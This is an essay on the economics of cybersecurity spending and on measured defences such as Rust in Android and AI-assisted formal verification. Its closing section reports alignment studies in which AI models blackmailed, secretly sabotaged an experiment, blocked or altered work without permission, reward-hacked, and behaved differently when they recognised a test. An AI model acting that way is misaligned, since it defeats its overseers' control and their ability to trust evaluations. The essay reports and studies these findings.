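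For two broad families of S, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best spending never exceeds vL/e, or about 37 percent of the expected loss. In the example, the best spending is 17 percent. The 37 percent limit does not hold in general, though people sometimes treat it as if it did. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed cases that meet all of the model's conditions and justify spending almost 50 percent. If one condition is slightly relaxed, the figure can approach 100 percent. In his examples, a fixed sum buys complete or nearly complete protection, so it can be worth spending a large share of the expected loss.

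Hardly any company knows its own S, which is a more practical weakness of the model. Gordon and Loeb also excluded national assets and catastrophic losses, so the 37 percent figure does not apply to how much a society should spend on preventing an AI catastrophe.

### Losses that fall on other people

The company in the example counts only its own $4 million loss. If a breach would cost its customers and suppliers another $36 million, the best amount to spend for society as a whole is about $1.3 million, which would lower the chance of a breach to 3.5 percent. The additional $967,000 would prevent about $3.1 million of expected loss, but only $306,000 of that would be the company's, so it has no financial reason to spend the money. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) warns that such externalities can make it rational for companies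 to spend too little.

*Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, compares how different countries handled disputed cash withdrawals. In the United States the bank had to prove that the customer was wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove that the bank was wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and suffered much more fraud than American banks, although they spent more on security. The countries differed in other ways too, but the comparison is good evidence that who bears the loss can matter more than how much is spent on security.

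A recent attack shows roughly how large the externality can be. In September 2025 hackers forced Jaguar Land Rover to stop making cars for five weeks. Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* reports that the attack harmed more than 5,000 other organisations. According to City AM's *£1.9bn price tag makes JLR Britain’s most expensive cyber attack*, analysts expected more than half of the cost to fall on the carmaker. On that estimate, other organisations lost somewhat less than the company did, whereas in the example they lose nine times as much. A company that stands to lose about £1 billion already has a strong reason to protect itself, so externalities can't fully explain attacks like this one.

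The same formula shows how much the size of the externality matters and what would happen if AI cut the cost of each unit of protection to a tenth.

| Case | Loss counted | Best spending | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company counts only its own loss | $4 million | $347,000 | 11 percent |
| Others lose as much as the company | $8 million | $532,000 | 8 percent |
| Others lose nine times as much | $40 million | $1,314,000 | 3.5 percent |
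| Own loss only, protection ten times cheaper | $4 million | $131,000 | 3.5 percent |
| Others lose nine times as much, protection ten times cheaper | $40 million | $437,000 | 1.1 percent |

Grants may achieve surprisingly little. If a funder gives the company $300,000 worth of security services, the company can cut its own spending from $347,000 to $47,000 and be exactly as exposed as before. Only the part of a grant above $347,000 makes anybody safer. If the funder instead paid 90 percent of the company's security spending, the company would choose the $1.3 million that is best for society, but the funder would pay almost $1.2 million of it.

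Making the company liable for other people's losses would have the same effect without a grant, as long as the company could pay. A company worth $10 million can't pay $40 million in damages, so it has little reason to guard against losses beyond $10 million. Cheaper AI labour would reduce the risk a lot even without new laws, provided attackers didn't benefit equally, but the company would still accept about three times the risk that is best for society.

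European law is moving towards liability for software. The European Union updated its product liability rules in 2024 (European Commission, *Liability for defective products*), and the revised rules treat software, including AI systems, as a product (PwC, *短期集中鼎談 欧州デジタル法規制の新潮流*, 2026, a discussion in Japanese). Consumers can claim compensation under these rules, but they would do little for a parts supplier that loses a month's orders because hackers have shut down its biggest customer.

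Insurance could help cover companies' losses from breaches and reward careful companies with lower premiums. It works well for house fires because few houses burn at the same time. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1 percent chance of a breach each year. If the breaches are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will hardly ever see more than 25. But if all the clients use the same program, it may see no claims for decades and then 1,000 in a week. The average is the same, but the insurer needs far larger reserves and must charge more. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), gave this as one reason so few companies had such insurance, and doubted that Microsoft could buy any if the law made it liable for flaws in its software.

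### Buyers who cannot tell good products from bad

Some customers would pay for secure software, but they can't tell which software is secure. Anderson compared the problem to a market with 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, where only the sellers know which is which. A buyer with even odds of getting a good car would pay $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only bad cars remain, and once buyers realise this, the price falls to $1,000. The problem is arguably worse for software because, as Anderson and Moore point out, often even the seller doesn't know how secure the product is.

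A practitioner with about 25 years of full-time work in security described the same problem in a 2022 online discussion. Every product claims to have excellent security, and making the claim is much cheaper than making it true. Even expert evaluators with the full source code and plenty of time have trouble checking the claim. Since buyers can tell only that a product might be a little safer, they usually won't pay much extra for it.

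Another participant, who had bought an iPhone largely because of Apple's security claims, objected that people do pay for security. The practitioner agreed that iPhones were probably somewhat safer than Android phones, but thought this had a lot to do with Apple's tighter control over apps, phone makers and mobile networks. The example shows that a reputation for security can sell phones, but not that buyers can judge whether the reputation is accurate. Small companies also don't have such a reputation.

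A funder could pay for independent testing and publish the results, but testers would have to repeat the work for every new version. Rules can go further by removing the worst products from shops, so that buyers no longer need to identify them. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is the most ambitious recent attempt. *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that since 11 September 2026, the Act has required manufacturers to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products. A full notification must follow within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. If the authorities published these reports by product, buyers could gradually compare track records.

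The Act's main requirements take effect in December 2027 and cover a product's design, development and maintenance. Tsai (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, quotes the developer Ron Elemans, who calls them "extremely heavy". For example, Elemans says, sellers must provide free security updates for at least five years, and the period restarts whenever somebody buys that version of an app. Such a rule might drive some small developers out of business, but developers who pay for proper maintenance would no longer have to compete against those who don't. Nobody can yet know whether the Act will reduce breaches, because its main requirements haven't taken effect.

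### Why the secure product arrives late

Buyers who could recognise a secure product might still never get the chance to buy one. The practitioner imagined two companies developing the same kind of product. Company A follows normal practice and cuts some corners. Company B aims for much better security, which takes at least twice as much time and money. One reason is that B can't simply reuse other people's code. If B wants to prove that its product is secure, it has to write everything from scratch or do a great deal of work to extend its proofs to code that was written without them.

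By the time B has something to sell, A may be on its second version, with new features and new security claims that nobody can check. Customers have got used to A's product, and other companies have built products that work with it. Both ask B to be compatible with A, which may mean copying behaviour that is difficult or impossible to secure. B's investors have to wait longer for a less certain return.

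Suppose, with invented numbers, that customers will spend $60 million on this kind of product. Company A spends $10 million on development and gets $40 million of the sales because it started early. Company B spends $20 million and gets the other $20 million. A makes $30 million in profit, and B breaks even. To match A's profit, B would have to charge two and a half times as much without losing any customers.

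Anderson saw the same incentive behind the attitude he summarised as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". A program is more valuable when more people use it, so an early lead tends to grow. The company also needs other developers to write software for its platform, and strict security makes their work harder. Anderson and Moore also say that once a platform dominates its market, its owner may add more security than users need, to keep them from switching to a competitor. Security added this late may protect the company's profits better than it protects customers.

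Cheaper AI labour could help a great deal with this cause, because B's disadvantage is mostly the extra programmers' time it needs. If AI reduced the extra development time from a year to a month, A's lead would be too short to matter much. This is the most promising part of Buterin's hope for AI-assisted formal verification. But A can use AI too, and could use it to launch even sooner. Rules that apply to both companies are more reliable. A funder could also pay for verified components that anyone may reuse, so that B doesn't have to write them all itself.

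### Attackers who pick the weakest target

Anderson and Moore compare computer security to the defence of a medieval city. If each family guards one stretch of the wall, the city is only as safe as the laziest family's stretch. In single combat between champions, only the best knight matters, and in a long war of attrition everyone's effort counts. Network defenders are often like the families on the wall. If each of 100 employees has a 1 percent chance of giving a caller their password, the caller has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one. If instead training makes 90 of them perfect, but the other ten skip it and have a 5 percent chance each, the caller's chance is still 40 percent.

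In Anderson's software example, a defender with a vast budget faces a part-time attacker. A program has a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. The attacker can test for 1,000 hours a year and finds about one bug. The defender can test for 10 million hours and finds about 10,000, but that is only 1 percent of the total, so there is a 99 percent chance that the defender has missed the attacker's bug. (Anderson wrote 100,000 bugs and 10 percent, but his figures imply 10,000 and 1 percent.) This corresponds to the stage of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve where both sides miss most flaws. Money helps much more if it pays for a change that removes a whole class of bugs, such as a better compiler, the tool that turns source code into a working program.

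An organisation that protects itself well may only be diverting attackers to other victims. The practitioner thought that skilled testers with enough time still almost always gained full control of a company's systems, and that two decades of improvements had mainly made this harder. When attacks become harder, many criminals choose another victim, but few give up crime.

Suppose a gang can attack 100 hospitals a year and attacks only those with weak security, of which there are 400. A funder who secures 200 of them prevents no attacks, because the gang still has 200 to choose from. The total falls only after the funder has secured more than 300. Yet a comparison between protected and unprotected hospitals would make the programme look very effective. When criminals choose their victims this way, a hospital can spend more on security than is best for society, because part of the spending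 only diverts attacks to other hospitals.

Weakest-link reasoning can also be too pessimistic. It suggests that nearly everyone should have suffered a serious attack by now, yet most internet users get through each year unharmed. Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) attributes this to the economics of attacking people in bulk. Knowing the name of somebody's dog may occasionally get a thief into a bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs costs more than the thief would earn.

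If an attack costs $1 per person and brings in $500 when it works, the attacker spends $100 to gain $500 when one person in 100 is vulnerable. When only one in 1,000 is vulnerable, the attacker spends $1,000 to gain the same $500, so the attack ends even though some people are still vulnerable. Cheap, basic protection for everybody can therefore be worth more than excellent protection for a few. The simplest way to provide it is through secure defaults, settings that protect people who never change them, and a law can require these of every manufacturer at once.

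Cheaper AI labour could undo the gain. If AI lowers the cost of the attack to 10 cents per person, an attack that succeeds with one person in 1,000 is as profitable as one that succeeded with one in 100 used to be. The argument is also not very reassuring about an attacker that wants access to one particular data centre and doesn't need to make a profit.

### Claims that nobody can test

A funder who wants to pay for the most effective security measures will find it hard to identify them. A successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but years without one don't show that it is secure. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) concludes from this that no observation can refute a claim that a security measure is necessary. For example, to refute an expert's claim that passwords must have at least eight characters to be secure, somebody would have to show that a shorter password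 is secure. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online shop for 15 years without trouble, but the expert can always reply that the attack hasn't happened yet.

New attacks therefore add measures to the list, and evidence never leads anyone to remove one. The list can become impossible to follow. Herley calculates that remembering a different random password of moderate strength for each of 100 accounts is like memorising the first 1,362 digits of pi. Experts can't agree on what to drop. Herley cites a survey of 231 experts who differed widely on which advice to users was most important.

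The weaker claim that a measure improves security is also hard to test. Lifeboats make no difference to passengers until a ship sinks. If 1 percent of organisations suffer a certain attack each year and a measure halves that, researchers would need about 4,700 organisations with the measure and 4,700 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference within a year. If the attack affects only one person in a million each year, they would need about 47 million people in each group.

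Some security advice is clearly right even without an experiment to test it. For example, Newman's essay for the Center for AI Safety mentions that in 2017 anyone could get into a sensitive application at the credit-reporting company Equifax by typing "admin" as both the username and the password. Herley's argument matters more after such obvious problems are fixed, when people with a large budget have to choose among many other sensible measures.

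Money can pay for large trials of measures against common attacks. Rules can require companies to report breaches and near misses, as airlines do and as Newman recommends. Cheap AI labour may help most, because test attacks like AISI's are now affordable. A company could therefore make a testable claim, such as that a particular model with a $10,000 budget can't reach its customer records. It could repeat the test after every change and drop measures that make no difference. Such tests wouldn't show that the network is safe from a better model or from an employee who takes a bribe.

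### Paying to pass the audit

When nobody can measure security, managers tend to buy what they can document. A security chief who follows the official checklist can say after a breach that the company did everything required, while one who ignored it in favour of better measures may lose their job. Anderson noted that, for the same reason, managers often buy from well-known suppliers even when they know the products are inferior.

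The certificates can also be unreliable. In an older American scheme, the government evaluated products it intended to use. Later schemes let the seller choose and pay the evaluator, so sellers looked for the one who would ask the fewest questions. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputes over products certified this way, and found the evaluation satisfactory in none of them. Disputed products are not a representative sample, but the incentive to choose a lenient evaluator is clear. The practitioner complained that some of the most heavily advertised standards cover so little that they mean almost nothing, and that attackers target whatever a standard leaves out.

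More money can make this worse if it comes with more compliance requirements. AI can write compliance documents cheaply, which might free staff for useful work or just encourage regulators to ask for more. The better remedy is to change the rules so that whoever relies on a certificate chooses the evaluator, and to rate suppliers on results, such as how quickly they release patches. The Cyber Resilience Act will require outside assessment of some important products, but it could repeat the old mistake if manufacturers can choose the most lenient assessor. Rules about specific practices still have some value, because some companies would otherwise do nothing.

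### Old systems that people still need

Even a perfect new product does not protect the machines already in use. If hospitals replace their scanners every 12 years, a secure model that goes on sale today will take about six years to replace half of the old scanners. Patching the old ones is slow too, and one patch may force a hospital to update several other programs to keep them working together.

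Under Gordon and Loeb's second family of formulas, S = v^(αz + 1), a company might sensibly leave its most vulnerable systems alone. Here α measures how much protection a dollar buys. If v is close to 1, the first dollars achieve very little because there are many other ways in. In one example with a possible loss of $400,000, spending is worthwhile only if the chance of a breach is between about 10 and 70 percent. With a loss of $4 million, the upper limit rises to about 97 percent. A hospital might therefore be right to give up on an old system that would be worth protecting if the hospital counted its patients' losses as well as its own.

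Rewriting all the world's software to the highest standard has been far too expensive. The world has perhaps 30 million programmers. If each costs $50,000 a year and verified software takes five times as long to write, the extra cost is about $6 trillion a year. Newman puts the combined annual cost of cyberattacks and cybersecurity in the hundreds of billions of dollars. If AI cut the extra cost by 95 percent, to about $300 billion a year, rewriting the most important software first would look quite attractive.

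AI can't make a hospital's scanner wear out faster, though, or test a new version on patients. Money can directly help with that part of the problem, because a funder can pay for early replacement. The British departments whose ageing systems had no funded repair plan evidently needed it. Rules that require long support can keep the problem from growing. The five years of updates in Elemans's example would be a real improvement for a cheap camera, but a building's heating controller may last 15 years, so much depends on how far manufacturers go beyond the minimum.

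### Too few people to do the work

More money doesn't immediately produce more security engineers. If 100 hospitals each want a specialist and only 60 specialists are available, a grant that lets one hospital pay more will usually take a specialist from another. If all 100 get the grant, salaries rise and 40 posts are still empty. Spending on training increases the number of specialists over several years, but a public body also has to keep the people it trains, as the British government's vacancies suggest. Rules that require every hospital to employ a specialist would make the shortage worse at first.

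Cheaper AI labour is the most obvious remedy for this problem. So far it has helped companies fix their own code much more than it has helped volunteers maintain open-source software, because someone who understands the program still has to decide whether a proposed fix is safe.

Open-source maintainers are also short of money because everyone can wait for someone else to pay. Suppose 1,000 companies use a free library, and $100,000 of maintenance would save each of them $500, or $500,000 in total. No company will pay $100,000 to save $500. Anderson and Moore describe a model by the economist Hal Varian in which the party that gains most for its effort does the work and everybody else benefits for free. If one bank stood to save $120,000, it would pay for the maintenance itself, so a funder who stepped in would mostly be saving the bank money. When nobody gains enough to act alone, the funder's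 $100,000 doesn't replace anyone else's spending, and the full $500,000 of benefit is additional, provided the maintainers have time to do the work.

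## Security measures that have measurably worked

Some security measures have produced measurable results. Most of the measurements count flaws, encrypted pages or hours online rather than prevented attacks, and other causes usually contributed to the results. One of the best-documented measures is a change of programming language in Android, Google's phone operating system.

### Memory-safe languages in Android

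The low-level parts of Android used to be written almost entirely in C and C++, which allow the mistake in the hospital's image library, where an oversized image overwrites neighbouring memory. Rust, a newer language, is memory-safe. Its compiler rejects code that might use memory after giving it back, and the compiled program checks that a position exists before writing to it. The oversized image would still crash the program, but the attacker would gain no control.

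Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022) reports that about 21 percent of new low-level code in Android 13 was in Rust, and that nobody had yet found a memory-safety flaw in that Rust code. According to Privacy Guides' *Less Than 20% of New Vulnerabilities in Android are Memory Safety Related* (2025), such flaws fell from 76 percent of Android's new vulnerabilities in 2019 to under 20 percent in 2025.

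A share can also fall because other flaws become more common, so the number of flaws is more informative. The Hacker News (2025) reports that memory-safety flaws in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 by 2024, when they made up 24 percent of all its flaws. These figures imply that the total fell by about a third, from about 290 to about 200, while other flaws roughly doubled, from 70 to around 150. Perhaps Android grew, or researchers looked harder for other flaws once the easy ones had gone. The overall fall is a good result, but it is much smaller than the fall in memory-safety flaws alone.

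Google did this without rewriting most of its old code. According to Privacy Guides, old code tends to have far fewer vulnerabilities than new code, so the choice of language matters most for new code. In the earlier example of a program with 1,000 serious flaws, audits removed 30 percent a year, but flaws in new code kept the total above about 667. If new code added no flaws, the same audits would leave about 118 after six years.

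Google's comparison of the two kinds of code is better evidence than the trend. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports one potential memory-safety flaw in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, against a historical rate of about 1,000 per million in C and C++. A rate based on one flaw is very uncertain, but even at the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval, about 5.6 flaws, Rust's rate would be roughly 900 times lower. Researchers have also had much longer to search the C and C++ code, but even if they had found only 1 percent of the flaws in the Rust code, its rate would still be 50 times lower.

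The single flaw was in an image decoder, in code that used Rust's "unsafe" mode, which relaxes some of the checks. About 4 percent of Android's Rust code uses this mode. Google found the flaw before release, and Android's memory allocator had already made it impossible to exploit by surrounding large blocks of memory with inaccessible memory. Defences like this, and better testing tools, may explain part of the fall in Android's total.

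Rust may have saved Google money. Vander Stoep found that Rust changes spent about 25 percent less time in review than C++ changes, and that engineers had to undo medium and large ones only about a quarter as often. He compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of developers, but the developers were not randomly assigned a language, and the figures leave out the cost of training developers.

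### Free certificates for websites

A web certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached the right site and encrypt the connection, so that nobody along the way can read or alter the page. Site owners once had to buy certificates and install them by hand, and many didn't bother. In December 2015 the non-profit Let's Encrypt began offering free certificates to anyone, with software that installs and renews them automatically.

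At that time Firefox users loaded about 40 percent of pages over encrypted connections, and by early 2020 they loaded about 80 percent that way. Let's Encrypt then served nearly 192 million websites on a budget of about $3.35 million a year, or less than two cents a site. Google and the network company Cloudflare also deserve some of the credit. Google had begun ranking encrypted sites higher in its search results and labelling unencrypted pages "not secure" in its Chrome browser, and Cloudflare had been offering free encryption.

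The benefit is real but narrow, because a scammer can get a free certificate for a fake bank website as easily as a real bank can.

### Removing fraudulent sites

Starting in 2016, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre paid a company to find fraudulent websites, such as fake banks, and ask the firms hosting them to take them down. Much of the work was automated. The typical time that a site impersonating the British government stayed online fell from 42 hours to 10. Britain's share of the world's phishing sites fell from about 5 percent to about 3 percent in a year and a half.

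The shorter lifetime is the more convincing result, because Britain's share would also fall if criminals moved their sites to another country and defrauded just as many people. Shortening the lifetime is also the right aim by Zoellner's growth ratio, although the number of thefts this prevents depends on when victims arrive. If they arrive evenly over the 42 hours, removing the site after 10 prevents about three quarters of the thefts. If 60 percent arrive in the first 10 hours, because the criminals sent all their emails at once, it prevents only 40 percent.

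The centre also promoted a standard that lets email providers reject messages with a forged government address before anyone reads them. Criminals can still register addresses that look similar.

### Deadlines and automatic repair

In November 2021 CISA ordered American federal agencies to fix every flaw on a public list of flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Agencies normally had two weeks to fix new flaws. Attackers exploit only a small fraction of known flaws, so agencies could use the list to decide where to start. By 2023 CISA reported that agencies were fixing listed flaws about nine days faster than unlisted ones, on average.

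Some of that difference would probably exist without a deadline, because a flaw that criminals are using gets more attention. The order also gave agencies no extra staff, so engineers may have postponed other repairs to meet the deadline. Two weeks is also a long time if an attacker using AI can turn a patch into an exploit in a day.

AI could shorten the stage before that, writing the patch. DARPA, the American military's research agency, tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Seven teams' systems searched open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws. Working without human help, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, and patched 11. The average task cost about $152.

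Those patching rates, 80 and 61 percent, are not directly comparable with the 12 percent in Project Glasswing, because Glasswing counts patches that maintainers have released, whereas a competition patch only had to satisfy the organisers. The challenge is good evidence that writing a patch is now cheap, but it did not measure whether any hospital installed one.

### How a proof about software works

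Formal verification rules out flaws by proving that a program meets its specification, an exact statement of what the program must do or must never do. For the hospital's image library, the specification might be that the library never writes outside its reserved memory, whatever image it processes.

Suppose the library reserves one byte for each pixel. It multiplies width by height to get the number of pixels and stores the result in 32 bits, which can count only to 4,294,967,295 before starting again from zero. Ordinary images are too small to expose the mistake, but an image 65,536 pixels wide and 65,537 high needs 4,295,032,832 bytes, and the stored result is 65,536. The library reserves 65,536 bytes and then starts writing more than four billion.

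Proving the specification requires showing that it holds for every width and height. Let N be the true number of pixels and R the number of bytes reserved. The library writes to positions 0 through N − 1, so it stays within its memory only if N is no greater than R. The proof fails because N is far greater than R for the large image. If the programmer makes the library reject every image with more than 4,294,967,295 pixels, N always equals R and the proof succeeds.

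Testing cannot give the same assurance. At a million inputs a second, a computer would need about 38 billion years to try every ten-byte input.

People and AIs can both make mistakes in a long proof, so a separate program called a proof checker examines every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing proofs for a checker to examine one of the best uses of language models. If a model writes a false step, the checker rejects it and the model must try again. The checker is small, so experts can examine it far more thoroughly than the proofs it accepts.

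The remaining assumptions are that the checker works, that the description of the programming language or processor is accurate, and that the specification matches what people want.

### From one kernel to 123 libraries

The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating system kernel, which controls programs' access to memory and hardware. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. At that rate of 435 lines of code per person-year, verifying the Linux kernel, which had about 40 million lines by early 2025, would take about 92,000 person-years.

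AI has greatly reduced the work needed for formal verification. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes using Claude to verify xv6, a 6,657-line kernel that MIT uses for teaching. The project took 102 days, including the time to develop the method, and found 11 bugs in the kernel, some of which could crash it. The proof is about 1.6 million lines long, or 240 lines for each line of code, but a program checks it, so nobody has to read it.

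Kaashoek and Zeldovich, who are experts in the field, had to plan the proof in detail, and their instructions to the AI were about three times as long as their paper. They also did not prove that xv6 is correct in every respect. One theorem guarantees that if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only that or one of a few permitted error messages. It does not guarantee that the system will print anything, so a kernel that froze would satisfy it. The proofs also do not rule out one program leaking data to another.

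In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem applied the approach to widely used software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Each library already had fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed it huge numbers of random inputs and check for crashes. Claude turned these tests into theorems about every input up to a certain size.

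EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that each of 239 test programs finishes normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The work took a few weeks. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the proofs run to about 180 million lines, and Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including a memory flaw in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

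The theorems cover only the parts of each library that the test programs use. They also assume a program that does one thing at a time, has a fixed amount of memory and contains all its code in a single file, whereas many real programs run several tasks at once and load libraries separately. In some cases the proof applies only to a version that Claude had patched, so it doesn't cover the older version inside a hospital's scanner.

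The proofs also concern programs compiled for RISC-V, a relatively simple processor design. Most office computers and servers use x86 processors, which are much harder to describe precisely. Fixing a bug in the source code fixes it on both, but a proof for the RISC-V version does not cover the x86 version. Others are developing proofs for x86. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, announced one that covers everything a Linux program does on an x86 processor, including the standard library it relies on.

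In November, Google DeepMind did something similar for Arm processors, the kind in most phones. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proved key security properties of the unmodified code behind the messaging app Signal. One is that someone who steals a user's current keys cannot read earlier messages. The 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which a few experts could realistically read.

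These projects show that verification now takes much less effort and that it finds real bugs. They are too recent to show whether verification reduces successful attacks.

### What proofs leave out

The most basic gap is a specification that omits something important. An image library that never crashes could still display the wrong patient's scan, and the 123-library theorems would not rule that out. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. Their company, Runtime Verification, sells help with these decisions, but the long instructions Kaashoek and Zeldovich gave Claude support the point.

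Flaws can also lie beneath the verified code. The blogger kirancodes tested a compression program that ten AI agents had written and proved correct in the language Lean, and found a memory flaw in the Lean runtime, which every Lean program needs to run. A formally verified cryptographic library from the company Cryspen produced wrong results because of a bug in an unverified layer. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026), a sharp criticism of Cryspen, points out that users do not care which layer had the bug. A week later, Bhargavan (2026) wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that Cryspen was revising its documentation to state more precisely what its proofs guarantee.

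Even the description of the hardware can be wrong. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the official mathematical description of RISC-V processors. If the description is accurate, a faulty or overheated chip may still behave differently.

A proof about software also doesn't cover the people who operate it or the systems around it. An administrator who leaves a password in an unprotected file, or gives it to a convincing caller, can let attackers in even if the software has been proven correct. In April 2026, thieves took $292 million from KelpDAO, a cryptocurrency service. According to Runtime Verification, every audited component on the blockchain had worked as specified, and the break-in happened in the ordinary systems around them.

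Verified software also has to replace what people already use. In *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, astrangeattractor warns that users might not switch, and that old languages such as COBOL may lack the precise mathematical description a proof requires.

### What the successes have in common

The most clearly successful security measures act at a point many systems depend on, remove a whole class of flaw, and require nothing from end users. EINSTEIN, the US government's network traffic monitor, is a useful test because it had two of these three features.

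| Measure | Shared point | Removes a whole class | Asks nothing of end users | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rust in Android | Yes | Nearly | Yes | Over three quarters fewer memory-safety flaws in five years |
| Free certificates | Yes | Yes, for traffic that someone could read or alter on the way | Yes | Encrypted page loads doubled |
| Proofs for 123 libraries | Yes | Yes, within the model | Yes | Hundreds of bugs fixed; effect on attacks unknown |
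| Removing fraudulent sites | Yes | No | Yes | Sites online for about a quarter as long |
| Patching deadlines | No | No | Yes, but a lot of technical staff | Listed flaws fixed about nine days sooner |
| EINSTEIN | Yes | No | Yes | Signatures for about 6 percent of the flaws GAO checked |

EINSTEIN's failure suggests that defending a shared point achieves little if the defence has to recognise each attack separately. Removing a whole class of flaw is probably the most valuable of the three features, especially against AI, because a better bug finder cannot find a flaw that does not exist. Patching deadlines seem to have helped without either of the first two features, though the benefit was modest and required continual work.

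A failure at a shared point can also be much worse. Hundreds of organisations can issue web certificates, and a browser that trusts one of them will normally accept its certificate for any site. In October 2026 OpenNET reported that an error in how one of these organisations, eMudhra, generated its keys had let people obtain certificates for any website. Attackers could therefore impersonate sites that had never dealt with eMudhra. The flaw in the Lean runtime was dangerous for the same reason, since proofs about individual Lean programs would not have removed it.

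The pattern may partly reflect what is easy to count. Google can count flaws in Android, and a browser maker can count encrypted pages. A hospital that keeps backups disconnected from its network may avoid paying a ransom, but no one counts that success. Such backups also depend on staff to make the copies and check that they work.

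## What an extra dollar buys in cybersecurity and in alignment research

Google could count the flaws in Android before and after its engineers changed programming language. Alignment researchers can measure their results in a similar way, and they can also use an identical control, which most evaluations of security programmes lack. They can take two copies of a model, give only one the new training, and put both through the same tests. Auditors, by contrast, could not compare a federal agency that used EINSTEIN with an identical one that did not.

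### What alignment research has achieved

Some of the best evidence comes from Kutasov and colleagues, who lowered a Claude model's rate of misbehaviour in the fictional scenarios about blackmail and sabotage from 22 percent to about 3 percent. In the version of their method that used conversations about ethical dilemmas, Claude drafted each piece of advice and then rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written description of how Claude should think and behave. The trained model misbehaved about 1 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent when the researchers skipped the rewriting. The finished data came to 3 million tokens, roughly the length of 20 or 30 novels, so the quality of the text evidently mattered more than the amount.

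In another experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well reduced its blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In tests on a smaller model, improvements of this kind persisted through later reinforcement learning.

By May 2026 Anthropic had used these methods on every model it released from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, and Opus 4.5 scored zero on the original scenarios. Scenarios that the trainers did not have in mind are a harder test. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed 12 models in a fictional AI company, where each had to help with an experiment it had supposedly objected to. Opus 4.5 never sabotaged the experiment secretly, but in 8 of 20 runs it blocked or altered the work without permission and told the team. Google's Gemini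 3.1 Pro sabotaged it secretly in 11 of 20 runs. This is only weak evidence for Anthropic's methods, because the models from OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek did not secretly sabotage the experiment either.

The reductions are large and the comparisons are fair, but they measure behaviour in invented situations, much as the Android figures count flaws rather than attacks. Kutasov and colleagues also do not claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking, the failure that led OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face.

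### Models that recognise a test

A firewall works the same way during an audit as on any other day, but a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* reports that in the original blackmail experiments, a model misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test and more when it stated that the situation was real.

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and misbehaves 10 percent of the time otherwise. If it recognises 60 percent of the tests, researchers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 4 percent. Now suppose a new training method lowers the measured rate to 1 percent. The model's misbehaviour rate outside tests may have fallen from 10 percent to 2.5 percent, or it may still be 10 percent, with the model now recognising 90 percent of the tests.

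Researchers can exclude runs in which a model writes that it suspects a test, as Lynch and colleagues did when choosing their main examples. This helps only if models write down their suspicions, and the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found cases where the model did not.

Suspecting a test does not always improve a model's behaviour, either. In 12 of its 20 runs, more than any other model, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. It secretly committed sabotage in 7 of those 12 runs, compared with 4 of the other 8. The numbers are too small to show that suspicion made it behave worse. But Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude sometimes treated the blackmail scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in science fiction. If a model is playing a part in an obvious fiction, the measured rate could be too high as well as too low.

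More ordinary problems also limit what the rates mean. A model that would sabotage one run in ten has a 12 percent chance of sabotaging none of 20 runs. Lynch and colleagues also searched deliberately for scenarios that produced bad behaviour, and adjusted this one mostly by testing it on Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another model's low rate may only mean that nobody has yet found the version of the scenario in which it behaves badly.

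Alignment research therefore has better experiments than cybersecurity but less reliable measurements. The measurements will probably become less reliable as models become more capable, since more capable models should be better at recognising tests. More realistic tests and tools that read a model's activations may be among the best uses of an extra dollar, because researchers need them to tell whether every other alignment project has worked.

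### How much money each field gets

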